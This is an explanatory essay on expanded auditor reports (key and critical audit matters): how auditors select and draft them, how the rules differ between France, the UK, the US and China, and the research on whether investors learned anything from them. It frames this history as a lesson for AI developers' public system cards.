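# Lessons from expanded auditor reports for what public AI system cards should disclose

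## What are expanded audit reports and AI system cards?

An expanded audit report is an auditor's report on a company's accounts that gives the standard opinion and also describes specific matters in the audit, typically the valuations and estimates that were hardest to audit that year. France has required such reports since 2003, the United Kingdom since 2013 and the United States since 2019, so accounting researchers have had time to study their effects. An AI system card is a public document in which an AI developer describes its model's capabilities and risks, the safety tests it ran and the safeguards it put in place. System cards are newer and have no settled form, so the longer experience with expanded audit reports is worth examining.

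### The audit and the old report

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which consist of the balance sheet, the income and cash flow statements, and explanatory notes. Some of the figures, such as cash in the bank, are matters of record. Many others are estimates, such as the value of a half-finished bridge to the contractor building it, or the number of this year's loans that will go bad. Managers know far more about such things than the shareholders who own the company, and they often have reasons to prefer flattering estimates. In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm checks the records against evidence, tests the estimates, and gives an opinion on whether the statements present the company's position fairly in all material respects.

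An error is material if its size or nature could affect the decisions of people who read the accounts. An auditor who sets the materiality threshold at £5 million does not undertake to find a missing £50,000. Larger errors may also remain after a favourable opinion, because auditors offer a high level of assurance, not certainty.

The company pays the auditor's fee, so the money ultimately comes from the investors the audit is meant to benefit. A board member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, made this point in the PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of an Auditing Standard on the Auditor's Report*. The arrangement is awkward because the auditor must question the estimates of the managers who run the company paying the fee. In listed companies, the audit committee, a committee of the board of directors, stands between the managers and the auditor.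 It oversees the audit and receives the auditor's private reports. US auditors must tell it about, among other things, the significant risks they identified, the company's accounting policies and estimates, any significant unusual transactions, and the company's dealings with related parties. This list comes from the PCAOB's case for reform, which the US securities regulator, the SEC, published as *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2017).

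Shareholders got much less. The American auditor's report of that time usually had three paragraphs, which named the financial statements, described an audit in standard words, and gave the opinion. Its form had hardly changed since the 1940s. An auditor could qualify the opinion, give an adverse one, or decline to give one, but most companies on the large stock markets received a clean, or "unqualified", opinion. A reader therefore learned little more than whether the company had passed, and could usually guess that beforehand. The studies that the PCAOB reviewed found that investors checked whether the opinion was clean and read no further.

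In *The art of conversation*, the accounting scholar Miguel Minutti-Meza (2021) compares this to a vehicle emissions test. Every owner learns whether their car passed, but some would also like to know how it compared with other cars, which a pass certificate doesn't show.

US standards allowed auditors to add a paragraph emphasising a matter in the accounts, but they rarely did. PCAOB staff found such paragraphs in only about 2 per cent of the filings of some 6,350 companies for 2014, and most merely pointed to a note that management had already written. The PCAOB offered several explanations. Companies were used to managers disclosing and auditors attesting, and might resist any other arrangement. Auditors feared lawsuits, and also that readers would mistake a comment on one item for a reservation about it. And an auditor who informs the market bears the cost of doing so, while others get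 most of the benefit.

### Why regulators wanted more

Complaints about the auditor's report predate the financial crisis of 2008, but the crisis turned them into a programme of reform. Banks had failed or needed rescue soon after receiving clean opinions, and people asked what the auditors had known. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the auditing standards that many countries adopt, had already jointly commissioned research in 2006 on how users saw the auditor's report. In May 2011 it opened a worldwide consultation on what some users of the report called an "information gap" (IAASB, 2011). By June 2012, when it published an *Invitation to Comment*, it had concluded that "the status quo is not an option".

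*Costs and Benefits of Reporting Key Audit Matters in the Audit Report* (Bédard, Gonthier-Besacier and Schatt, 2014) gives the usual definition of the information gap as the difference between the information users want and what they can get from the company's disclosures and the auditor's report. It is narrower than the "expectations gap", which also covers mistaken beliefs about what auditors are supposed to do. The belief that auditors search for every fraud, for example, needs to be corrected. The information gap affects readers who want to know something the report leaves out, such as which estimate worried the auditor most. Before the reforms, the audit committee had that information but readers did not.

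The gap had widened because companies had become more complex and global, and because accounting rules relied increasingly on estimates and on "fair value", the price an asset would fetch today. Market prices give the fair value of a government bond, but the fair value of an asset that seldom trades comes from a model whose assumptions are a matter of judgement. A one-word verdict poorly summarizes an audit that consisted largely of arguing about such assumptions.

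The PCAOB argued for expanded audit reports as a way to reduce information asymmetry, where one party to a transaction knows more than the other. Investors know less than managers about the company, and less than auditors about the audit. The regulator could directly narrow the gap with auditors by having them tell investors where the difficult judgements lay. It reasoned that this would also narrow the gap with managers, because investors would better understand the managers' figures.

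### What they hoped for, and who doubted it

Regulators mainly hoped that expanded audit reports would inform readers better. A description of the hardest matters in the audit might add new information or direct readers to the notes that deserved careful reading, which is useful in an annual report of several hundred pages. Readers could also compare a company's hardest matters with its competitors' or with its own from the year before.

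They also hoped for closer scrutiny. An investor who learns that the auditor struggled to value a mine can question management about it, and can consider how the auditor handled the problem when voting on whether to keep the auditor. The prospect of such questions might also improve the audit. Auditors who must describe their work on the mine in public have a reason to do more of it, audit committees have a reason to ask about it, and managers have a reason to write a better note on the mine because the auditor's report will refer readers to it. The IAASB listed much the same benefits in *The New Auditor's Report* and also hoped for more "professional skepticism", the auditor's trained reluctance to take management's word for things. The PCAOB thought that accounting firms might even begin to compete on how informative their reports were.

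When the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, consulted on its draft rule in early 2013, 31 organisations and individuals replied. By Minutti-Meza's count, 58 per cent expected the rule to help readers judge audit quality, and 52 per cent worried about boilerplate, meaning standard wording that could appear unchanged in another company's report. The PCAOB's 2016 draft met more opposition in the United States, where half of the 88 letters opposed the requirements and about a third supported them. Investors were overwhelmingly in favour. Many companies and audit committee members argued that auditors would either repeat what management had already disclosed, at extra cost, or disclose information that the company was not legally required to reveal.

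These complaints reflected a disagreement about the auditor's role. In the traditional view, managers provide information about the company and the auditor gives an opinion on it. An auditor who also informs the public takes over part of the managers' job and may contradict them. The reformers replied that investors wanted to hear from the auditor because the auditor is independent of management. The resulting rules are a compromise. Auditors must describe hard matters, but standard setters discourage them from disclosing facts about the company that it has not published itself.

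The regulators had little evidence to support this decision. The PCAOB acknowledged that early research on whether expanded reports informed anyone was inconclusive, and that it could not quantify the costs. It relied instead on steady investor demand and encouraging reports from Britain, where the new rules were already in force.

### The rules, country by country

France had acted first, before the crisis. After the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, it passed a Financial Security Act that required auditors to justify their assessments. Under the resulting professional standard, as Bédard and colleagues describe it, the auditor names the subject, refers the reader to the relevant note in the financial statements, summarises the work done and states a conclusion. For about a decade no other country had anything similar, and France's representative at the IAASB called it a laboratory.

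The FRC followed in June 2013. *Revised standard aims to increase transparency of UK auditor's reports* (Tysiac, 2013) quotes Nick Land, who chaired the FRC's audit council, on the advantage of a fuller description over the "binary pass/fail model". The British rule at first applied only to companies with a premium listing on the London Stock Exchange. Unlike most later rules, it required auditors to disclose their materiality threshold.

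| Applies to | Where | What auditors must describe |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from 2003 | France | "Justifications of assessments" |
| Financial years ending from September 2013 | UK | The risks of material misstatement with the greatest effect on the audit, plus materiality and scope |
| Periods ending on or after 15 December 2016 | Countries using the international standard, ISA 701 | Key audit matters |
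| Years ending on or after 30 June 2019 (largest companies) or 15 December 2020 (most others) | US, under standard AS 3101 | Critical audit matters |
| Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 | UK, under ISA (UK) 701 as revised in May 2026 | Key audit matters, with what the auditor found where that is relevant to readers |

Audit systems use different terms for broadly similar disclosures. A risk of material misstatement (RMM), the term the UK used in 2013, is a risk that the accounts contain an error large enough to matter to readers. A key audit matter (KAM), the international term the UK adopted in 2016, is one that the auditor judged most significant in this year's audit. Under the PCAOB's definition, an American critical audit matter (CAM) must concern material accounts or disclosures and must have involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment". In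 each system, the report keeps the traditional audit opinion and adds descriptions of these risks or matters.

Minutti-Meza reports that 67 jurisdictions had adopted the international rules by January 2020. They included Hong Kong and mainland China, which together added thousands of listed companies. The United States took longest, as the PCAOB first consulted in 2011 and adopted its standard in June 2017, after two full drafts and 491 comment letters.

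The FRC revised the British standard in May 2026 because the reports had disappointed some of the people who asked for them. The FRC (2026) said that auditors' reports had grown longer and were often full of boilerplate that added little for readers. It cut some standard passages and asked auditors to say more about what they had found. Unless a firm adopts the new standard early, its first full-year reports under it will not appear before the end of 2027. In the United States, the PCAOB has not yet decided whether to change anything. According to its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, comments gathered during 2026 showed disagreement about how useful CAMs are, and the staff plan a further review before taking any other step.

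### System cards

The system card descends from the "model card", which Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors, most of them then at Google, proposed in 2019. Their paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, observed that developers released machine-learning models with no standard documentation, so people could easily use a model for purposes it did not suit. It proposed that every released model should come with a card of a page or two stating who built the model, what it was for, what data the developers had trained and tested it on, and how well it performed. The card should also report performance separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide bad results for some of them. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates for men and women and for younger and older faces.

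Unlike a smile detector, which has one task, the large language models that followed can write essays, computer code and chemistry homework, and no developer can list everything people will do with them. As models became more general, the leading developers began to use the cards to report on dangers as well as performance. The cards described, for example, whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and what the developer had done about it. OpenAI published such a document with its GPT-4 model in March 2023 and called it a system card, a name that covers the filters and usage rules around a model as well as the model itself. Some developers still call them model cards or model reports. Some of these documents are now more than a hundred pages long.

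The developer's staff write the card, sometimes with contributions from external reviewers (people or organizations outside the company who test the model or examine the developer's safety claims). The card's readers include businesses deciding whether to build on the model, safety researchers, journalists and government officials. They have little other information to rely on because most of the evidence from testing stays inside the company.

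Shareholders were in much the same position before the audit reforms. In both cases an expert has to describe difficult judgements to outsiders who cannot easily check them, although an auditor reports on another company's accounts and a developer reports on its own product. Audit regulators have spent more than twenty years trying to get auditors to describe such judgements usefully, and researchers have measured some of the results.

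## How do auditors choose and describe a key audit matter?

Auditors choose key audit matters from the matters they have already raised with the company's audit committee. Most of these come from the audit plan, which the team drew up months before the report. The public therefore sees a few items from a long private exchange. The rules cover both which items the auditor picks and how the auditor may describe them.

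### From the audit plan to the audit committee

When auditors plan an audit, they decide where the accounts are most likely to be badly wrong. They call the most serious risks of misstatement "significant risks". The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 701 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), which reproduces the international standard, ISA 701, with British additions, defines these as risks near the top of the scale once the auditor has considered both how likely an error is and how large it could be. Some significant risks appear in nearly every audit, because auditors must presume that a company might record revenue fraudulently and must always treat managers' power to override the company's controls as a significant risk.

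Most of the other risks come from familiar sources. Minutti-Meza's *The art of conversation* lists the company's own recent reports, large or unusual transactions during the year, new accounting standards, the team's experience of similar companies, and the audit firm's standing list of areas to watch. Early in the engagement, the auditor gives the audit committee a short list of these risks, usually in a document or slides. It names and briefly describes each risk, outlines the planned work, and sometimes grades the risk as high or medium. The auditor gives little detail because a company that knew exactly what the auditor would test could prepare for it.

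When the work is nearly finished, the auditor returns to the committee with findings and explains how the team dealt with each risk identified during planning. The auditor must also report any significant difficulties in the audit and the main matters discussed with management.

Minutti-Meza describes these communications as "tightly scripted" and infers that few KAMs will concern a previously unknown risk, since most will have appeared in the plan or in the company's reports. That is probably right in the usual case, but under the FRC standard the final choice depends on the results of the audit. An area can be added late, for example because the team expected to rely on the company's controls and found that they had not worked.

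### The two definitions

The international and American rules then apply different tests to this pool of matters. The American test comes from the PCAOB's *AS 3101*.

| | Key audit matter (ISA 701 and its UK version) | Critical audit matter (AS 3101) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Matters the auditor communicated to the audit committee | Matters the auditor communicated, or had a duty to communicate, to the audit committee |
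| Test | "Of most significance in the audit" of this period's accounts, in the auditor's professional judgement | Involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment" |
| Link to the accounts | Not part of the definition | Must relate to accounts or disclosures that are material |
| What the auditor considers | Risk of misstatement; judgements in areas where management also had to use significant judgement; major events and transactions | Much the same, plus the subjectivity of the audit work, the effort and specialist skill it took, and the nature of the evidence |
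| If there are none | The auditor must say so, but this is rare for a listed company | The auditor must say so, but the PCAOB expects at least one in most audits |

To choose key audit matters, the auditor first identifies the matters that required significant attention, then decides which of those mattered most. The FRC text says that a long list may conflict with the idea of selecting the most significant matters, and suggests that the auditor consider which subjects produced the longest or most robust discussions with the audit committee. British auditors must also include the assessed risks that most affected the audit strategy, the allocation of resources and the direction of the team's efforts, a requirement retained from the British rule of 2013.

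The CAM definition instead sets a threshold, and every matter that meets it belongs in the report, however many there are. Because the definition includes matters "required to be communicated" to the audit committee, an auditor can't keep an awkward matter out of the report by failing to mention it to the committee.

The required link to material accounts also narrows the American category. The PCAOB's *Implementation of Critical Audit Matters* (2019) states that a matter without such a link "cannot be a CAM". Suppose a company replaces its main computer system halfway through the year and the auditor spends weeks working out whether the new one is reliable. Under the international rules, the changeover may itself be a KAM. An American auditor would have to link it to the accounts it affected, although one CAM may relate to many accounts.

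For *Old Institutions, New Report*, Griffith, Rousseau and Zehms interviewed 30 senior American auditors about how they apply the test. Most worked at the four largest firms, and the interviews took place in the second half of 2020, just after the first year of CAMs. The auditors said that a team enters every matter discussed with the audit committee in a spreadsheet supplied by the firm, adds items from its own risk assessment and from the notes to the accounts, and checks each against the PCAOB's criteria. One partner began with close to 60 matters, looked further at about 15, and reported two.

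Auditors gave the most weight to the uncertainty of an estimate, the risk of misstatement, the use of specialists and the amount of audit effort. Valuations and other complex estimates, taxes, business acquisitions and revenue were the most common subjects among both the matters considered and those reported. Teams also considered fraud risk and internal controls, but were less likely to report them. Nearly all the auditors (93 per cent) were reasonably certain of their CAM topics by the interim stage of testing, well before the end of the audit. A national office partner admitted that many teams knew which matters to report without the spreadsheet and could have started writing. The firm still made them complete it so that they would document everything the standard required.

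The PCAOB's requirement is unusually broad. Auditors must document whether each matter was a CAM, and why, if it went or should have gone to the audit committee and relates to material accounts or disclosures. The explanation must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement to follow. A team that starts with 60 matters may therefore write dozens of explanations for a report that contains two CAMs. The FRC rule covers fewer matters. Auditors must justify their decisions about the matters that required significant attention, but need not explain why the others did not.

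These records stay in the auditor's files, which the regulator's inspectors can read but investors cannot. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, a staff bulletin for auditors of smaller public companies, describes common failings found in inspections. Some auditors did nothing to determine whether there were any CAMs. Others left out matters they should have considered, or inaccurately described in the published report how they dealt with a CAM.

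### What an entry must contain

Under both the American and international requirements, each entry has a heading, an explanation of why the auditor chose the matter, an account of how the audit addressed it, and a reference to the related part of the financial statements.

KPMG's report on the 2019 accounts of Unilever, the consumer goods company, has a typical entry on customer discounts. Unilever finalises some discounts only after the year has ended, so it had to estimate what it still owed its customers, which it put at €3,476 million. KPMG said it chose the matter because contract terms varied, evaluating them took significant effort, and local managers under pressure to meet targets might manipulate the figure. It then described how its team tested controls over the calculation, compared the figure with an expectation based on the previous year's, checked a sample against the contracts,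 and looked for unusual manual entries in revenue.

Auditors have most freedom in the account of how they addressed the matter. Under paragraph 14 of AS 3101, the PCAOB lets them describe any one or more of four things:

- the response or approach most relevant to the matter;
- a brief overview of the procedures;
- an indication of the outcome of those procedures;
- key observations, meaning what the auditor found.

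An American auditor can therefore comply by listing only the procedures performed. A reader may learn that the auditor tested the assumptions behind a valuation without learning whether the auditor found them cautious or optimistic. Auditors have the same options under ISA 701, but in Britain they must also include key observations where these are relevant to readers.

An entry must not read like a separate audit opinion on one item in the accounts. American auditors may not use language that disclaims or plays down their responsibility for the matter, and the FRC cautions against suggesting that the auditor has left it unresolved. If a matter were unresolved and the auditor had to qualify the opinion, the explanation would belong in another section of the report. Every ordinary KAM is therefore a problem that the auditor considers solved, at least well enough to support the opinion. The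 international rules allow an auditor to withhold a KAM where the law forbids disclosure or, in extremely rare cases, where the harm would outweigh the public benefit. British auditors of banks, insurers, listed companies and other "public interest entities" cannot use the second exception.

British auditors must publish both the materiality threshold and "performance materiality", a lower figure used in the detailed work so that several small errors do not add up to a material one. They must also explain the judgements behind both figures, outline the scope of the audit, and say how that scope addressed the main risks. At Unilever, KPMG set materiality at €380 million, or 4.6 per cent of pre-tax profit, and its work covered 79 per cent of revenue. Readers can use these figures, which American reports do not contain, to calculate that the estimate for discounts was about nine times the materiality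 threshold.

Minutti-Meza also notes that British entries often record whether a risk has risen or fallen since the previous year and what the auditor told the audit committee about it, while American entries usually give only the title, the description and the auditor's response.

### Drafting, review and publication

A senior manager on the audit team usually writes the first draft, according to Griffith and colleagues. The firm supplies a template with a space for each required element, and often a writing guide. One guide advised care with the word "review", because in auditing it can suggest a weaker form of assurance, in which the auditor reports only that they noticed nothing wrong. Another guide warned against presenting new information or stating conclusions. The partner who described it thought the warning about conclusions was especially necessary, since auditors learn to write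 down their conclusions.

The partner in charge of the audit reviews the draft and sends it to the firm's national office, a central group of technical experts. At one firm the national office read every CAM in the first year, and from the second year asked to see only those that were new or had changed significantly. Drafts went back and forth several times. The PCAOB staff encourage review by people outside the audit team because they can check whether a draft is complete, accurate and specific to the company. The interviews suggest that a national office also has an interest in keeping wording similar, because it can see how the firm's other teams and its competitors have described similar CAMs, and auditors' informal rules of thumb favoured staying close to those descriptions.

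Management and the audit committee see the text next, often well before the end of the year, so the national office may begin its own review as early as the second quarter. Some partners told Griffith and colleagues that clients had few comments or none, but another recalled "a lot of wordsmithing", mostly by management and its lawyers. After these discussions, one team rewrote its entries and sent them through the national office again. Clients seem to have influenced the wording more than the choice of subjects. The typical auditor reported having no disagreements with management or the committee, and not changing their mind about which CAMs to report or how many.

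Before publication, the team updates its spreadsheet with anything raised at the latest committee meetings and checks the description of its work against its files. The entries then appear in the auditor's report alongside the opinion, and the company should already know what they say. The large firms had rehearsed the process with most of their listed clients in 2018, and one partner found the published text almost identical to the rehearsal.

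### Information the company has not published

The early drafts also help prevent the auditor from being the first to reveal something about the company. Under ISA 701, original information is any information about the company that it has not made public, whether in its accounts, a press release or an investor briefing. Management and the board are responsible for disclosing it, so the auditor should try not to provide it "inappropriately" in a KAM. An auditor who cannot explain a matter without unpublished facts may still include them, unless the law prevents it, but the FRC text suggests encouraging management to disclose them instead.

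The American position is looser as written. When the PCAOB adopted the rule, it stated that no standard or SEC requirement prohibits auditors from reporting what management has not disclosed. Under AS 3101, the auditor "is not expected" to provide such information unless it is necessary to explain why the matter is a CAM or how the audit addressed it. Those explanations are the two main things an entry must contain, so the exception could in principle be wide.

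In practice, American auditors rarely use their CAMs to reveal information that the company hasn't disclosed. Ninety per cent of the auditors Griffith and colleagues interviewed made it a priority to keep such information out. Some found this difficult, because clients tended to disclose as little as possible about complex subjects, and a specific description soon went beyond what the client had said. One partner, writing about a matter already in the news, left the entry "somewhat vague on purpose". More often, auditors showed management the draft and suggested that the company expand its own note first. Investors may then learn something new, but it comes from the company, and the auditor's entry repeats it.

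A second reason for overlap is the American definition of a CAM. SEC rules already required managers to discuss their critical accounting policies and estimates, which are the ones that matter most to the company's results and require management's "most difficult, subjective, or complex judgments". The CAM definition is nearly the same, except that it refers to the auditor's judgement instead of management's. Minutti-Meza calls this resemblance a "conceptual circularity". Auditors must also discuss these policies and estimates with the audit committee, which adds to the overlap because many candidate CAMs then come from management's list.

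The two lists can differ. A forecast may be hard for managers to make but fairly simple to audit if good outside evidence exists. Managers may also be confident in a figure that the auditor struggles to verify. The PCAOB's selection factors include the auditor's difficulties with procedures and evidence, which gives an auditor grounds to depart from management's list. The circularity argument is based on an interpretation of the rules. It gives a reason to expect repetition but doesn't measure how much there is.

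### Two lists for Unilever

Unilever reports under both systems, so its 2019 reports allow a direct comparison. Minutti-Meza found that the auditor's report in its American filing contained two CAMs. One concerned possible tax liabilities in Brazil. The other concerned transfer pricing, the prices that companies within a group charge each other, which affect how much tax the group pays in each country. In Unilever's annual report, under the international rules, the auditor listed both as KAMs, along with three others: revenue recognition, investments in subsidiaries, and intangible assets with no fixed lifespan, such as brands.

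Two of the five KAMs arose from the separate accounts of Unilever's parent companies, which the annual report also contains, so the definition explains at most part of the gap between five and two. For the consolidated accounts, which treat the whole group as one business, KPMG listed only three KAMs: the two tax matters and the discounts that affect revenue. A parent's investment in its subsidiaries is an asset in its own accounts and disappears when the accounts of the group are combined. The FRC standard mentions this investment as a KAM that may arise only at the parent.

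The two lists for the group's accounts differ only in that the American report omits discounts. This is surprising because KPMG listed its KAMs under the international rules in decreasing order of significance and put discounts first. They cannot have been left out for being too small, given the materiality threshold. The most likely explanation is that discounts took a lot of work to audit but did not require especially difficult judgement, whereas the outcome of a tax dispute is hard to judge however much work the auditor does. But audit effort is also one of the PCAOB's factors, so another auditor could reasonably have decided that discounts were a CAM as well.

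The wider figures also suggest that the definitions leave auditors considerable discretion. Different definitions might explain why British reports typically contain three or four KAMs and American reports only one or two CAMs. But the PCAOB's *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022) found that, among auditors all applying the American definition, those based outside the United States reported more CAMs on average than those inside it. The PCAOB's staff thought that the foreign firms might have carried over habits from reporting KAMs. Among the largest companies, the average number of CAMs in a report also fell from 1.69 in the first year to 1.43 in the third, although the definition had not changed.

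## Did the new disclosures tell investors anything new?

The new disclosures probably told investors very little that was new, at least about large companies. Researchers in several countries looked for unusual trading when expanded audit reports came out, and most found none. One team also found most of the risks from the reports in documents the companies had already published. Some studies of Chinese companies and of bank loans did find signs of new information, but their designs make it harder to tell whether the audit reports were the cause.

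### How researchers test for new information

If a document contains news about a company's value, some investors who read it will buy or sell, and the share price or trading volume should change. Researchers therefore check for these changes in a short window around publication, usually three days, using a method called an event study. The method has stayed essentially the same since the late 1960s, according to the textbook chapter *Event studies*.

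Share prices also move for reasons that have nothing to do with the company, so researchers first subtract the part of the change due to general market movement and call the remainder the abnormal return. For example, if a company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market rises 0.5 per cent over the three days around its annual report, the shares should rise by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 per cent. If they fall 1.4 per cent instead, the abnormal return is −1.4 − 0.6 = −2.0 per cent.

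An audit report may be bad news about one company and good news about another. If their abnormal returns are −2 and +2 per cent, the average is zero, even though both reports moved share prices. Many studies therefore ignore the sign and average the sizes, which here gives 2 per cent.

Researchers also measure abnormal trading volume, because news can change individual investors' minds without changing the price. If half of them find a report reassuring and half find it alarming, many shares may change hands at about the old price. *Research Insights—Consequences of Changing the UK Auditor's Report*, a summary published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), explains that abnormal returns reflect the average change in investors' beliefs, while abnormal volume reflects changes in the beliefs of individuals.

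Comparing trading before and after a new rule can mislead, because markets are calmer in some years than in others. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by subtracting the change among companies that the rule did not cover. Suppose the average size of the abnormal return rises from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent among companies with expanded reports, and from 3.0 to 3.4 per cent among companies without them. The rises are 0.5 and 0.4 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the expanded reports is 0.1 point. This assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years, but cannot observe whether they would have stayed parallel without the rule.

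The audit report is also published in the annual report, so any reaction could be to something else in the same document. A similar problem affected research on going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. Some early studies found that share prices fell when American companies received these opinions. *The art of conversation* recounts a later study, which found that most of the fall was a reaction to earnings announcements made at about the same time.

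### The first British reports

*Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) compared the premium-listed companies that the 2013 rule covered with companies on the Alternative Investment Market (AIM), which it did not yet cover. AIM is a London Stock Exchange market for smaller companies, with lighter regulation. The study spanned the two years before the rule and the two years after it, and excluded banks and other financial companies.

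According to IFAC's summary of an early version of the study, the average auditor's report grew from 757 words to about 2,400. It typically described one risk that the audit committee's own report did not mention.

Gutierrez and colleagues found no evidence that the rule changed abnormal returns or trading volume around the annual report. They also found no stronger reaction to reports that were longer, listed more risks or contained more risks that the audit committee had left out. Among the longest quarter of reports, they found a smaller price reaction after the rule, but no similar drop in trading volume.

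The comparison has weaknesses. AIM companies are so much smaller than premium-listed ones that the researchers could not match them one to one, although both groups had followed similar trends before the rule. The UK's corporate governance code also changed at about the same time, and audit committees began to describe the significant accounting issues they had considered. Premium-listed companies' annual reports therefore gained two new descriptions of difficult accounting at once. If prices had moved more, it would have been hard to tell which description caused it. They didn't, so investors seem to have found little news in either.

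### Three explanations for the missing reaction

Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2022) studied the same British reform in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?* and also found no investor reaction in the days around publication. They then tested three possible explanations.

The researchers tested windows longer than three days, because investors might need weeks or months to work through a new kind of disclosure. They still found no reaction.

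Another possibility was that auditors had described things that did not matter. To test this, the researchers modelled share prices from companies' earnings and book value (assets minus liabilities). The relationship differed where auditors had listed more risks, in a way that suggested those risks reflected real uncertainty in the accounts. Companies with more listed risks also tended to have lower cash flow later, so the auditors had apparently picked relevant subjects.

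The remaining explanation was that investors already knew about the risks. The researchers took each risk in the audit reports and searched for it by hand in documents the company had published earlier, including annual reports, earnings announcements and transcripts of calls with analysts. Companies had already disclosed the great majority of the risks, mostly in earnings announcements and annual reports. The researchers could not obtain every transcript, so they may have missed some earlier disclosures.

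Finding no price reaction means little if the test could not have detected one, so Lennox and colleagues calculated the smallest effect they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting. It was a price change of about 0.19 per cent for each additional risk in a report, or £1.9 million for a company worth £1 billion. A typical reaction much larger than that would probably have shown up.

They also looked separately at risks that companies had not disclosed before. Disclosing these had no measurable effect on prices either, though the test could have detected a reaction of about 0.3 per cent per risk. Investors' prior knowledge can't explain this result, because the auditor had named something new.

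A likely reason is that investors assumed the auditor had dealt with the problem. *The art of conversation* sets out three conditions for an expanded report to affect a share price: the report must contain new information, the information must be relevant to the company's value, and it must reveal a threat that the audit may not have fully addressed. The last condition is hard to meet under rules that forbid auditors to present a key audit matter (KAM) as an unresolved problem. An investor may read about a new risk, see that the auditor tested it and gave a clean opinion, and reasonably leave their valuation of the company unchanged.

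The explanation that investors already knew about the risks also doesn't show why companies had disclosed them. Auditors encourage management to publish new facts first, so the rule might lead companies to inform investors before the audit report comes out. A test around the report's publication would then miss that benefit.

Li, Xing and Zhao (2022), in *Does extended auditor disclosure deter managerial bad-news hoarding?*, studied crash risk, the tendency of a share price to fall suddenly. A share price can crash when managers who have been withholding bad news have to release it all at once. From 2010 to 2016, crash risk fell among British companies that had to publish expanded reports, relative to companies that did not. The tone of company announcements also changed in a way that suggested managers were releasing bad news in smaller amounts and more often. The effect was stronger where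 the public had little other information about the company.

This evidence is indirect, and the fall in crash risk was sizeable only in the first year. Anticipation of the rule is also unlikely to explain most of what the search of earlier documents found, because the British regulator announced the rule less than four months before it took effect, and companies had little time to add risks to the previous year's documents. But the result is a reason not to conclude that a disclosure rule produced no information just because the published disclosure did not move prices.

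### America, France and smaller companies

In the United States, the PCAOB's *Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2020) reported no evidence that investors, on average, responded to the content of CAMs at the largest listed companies in the first year. When the requirement reached smaller companies, the PCAOB again found no systematic response in share returns. Its staff suggested that investors might still be learning to use CAMs. In surveys, investors who read CAMs gave more favourable answers.

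The American rule applied to the largest companies first, which gave researchers a comparison group. In a letter to the PCAOB, Minutti-Meza (2020) and four other accounting academics compared large companies that had CAMs with somewhat smaller ones that did not yet have them. The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted share prices in the middle of the first reporting season. When the academics excluded the weeks after mid-February 2020, they found that the rule had only a nominal effect. When they included those weeks, the two groups differed, but because of changes at the companies without CAMs. A careless reader could have mistaken the pandemic's effect on those companies for an effect of the new reports.

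France had the oldest rule, so investors there had the most time to get used to the disclosures. *Consequences of Expanded Audit Reports* (Bédard, Gonthier-Besacier and Schatt, 2019) examined French reports from 2002 to 2011 and found no significant change in returns or trading volume when auditors first had to justify their assessments. New justifications in later years produced no significant reaction either. These results make it less convincing that investors merely needed more time, though the parallel is imperfect because French entries follow a different rule from KAMs and CAMs.

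A more serious objection is that most of these studies concern large companies, which analysts and journalists follow so closely that an auditor is unlikely to be the first to tell the market anything. Small companies with few followers should be a better test. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues studied such companies after Britain extended its rule to AIM in 2017. An early version of their study found slightly more trading around AIM companies' annual reports, but the result depended heavily on how they measured it. The published version, *The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies* (2025), concludes that the reports had negligible information value for investors. Some differences in content were associated with differences in investors' reactions, but company size and outside monitoring made no further difference.

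Auditors of AIM companies also wrote shorter reports with fewer KAMs, so the investors who might have had the most to learn got less to read. The result is therefore stronger evidence about what the actual reports did than about what a detailed report could do for a small company.

### The contrary evidence from China

Hong Kong adopted the international rules in December 2016, and most of mainland China followed a year later. In *Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor's Report*, Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2019) compared companies in the two markets while only one had the new reports. They found no compelling evidence that KAMs gave investors new information, based on abnormal returns, trading volume and the gap between traders' buy and sell offers.

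Another team reached the opposite conclusion. About 95 mainland Chinese companies whose shares also trade in Hong Kong had to publish key audit matters (KAMs) a year before other mainland companies. *Informativeness of the expanded audit report* (Goh, Li and Wang, 2019) compares these dual-listed companies with companies listed only on the mainland. The published version, *Informativeness of key audit matters* (Goh, Lee and colleagues, 2024), focuses on the mainland-only companies and compares the periods before and after the rule.

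In both versions, trading volume around the annual report increased. Share prices also responded more strongly to a given surprise in earnings, which would make sense if investors trusted the earnings more. Each company's share price moved less closely with the rest of the market, a sign that investors were using more information about the company itself. All three changes were larger for companies that were small, followed by few analysts, or not state-owned, as one would expect if expanded reports help most where other information is scarce. In the earlier version, Goh and colleagues also found that downloads of audit reports rose relative to downloads of full annual reports, so people seem to have been looking for them.

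Abnormal returns, however, showed little or no effect. The higher trading volume could still mean that investors changed their minds in different directions. Goh acknowledged to Pallister, in *Do Chinese investors trust expanded audit reports?*, that a before-and-after comparison is less rigorous than difference-in-differences because it can also capture anything else that changed in the same year. The team ran a difference-in-differences test as a check and found similar results, but one side of that comparison consists of fewer than a hundred dual-listed companies, which differ from other mainland companies in more than their audit reports.

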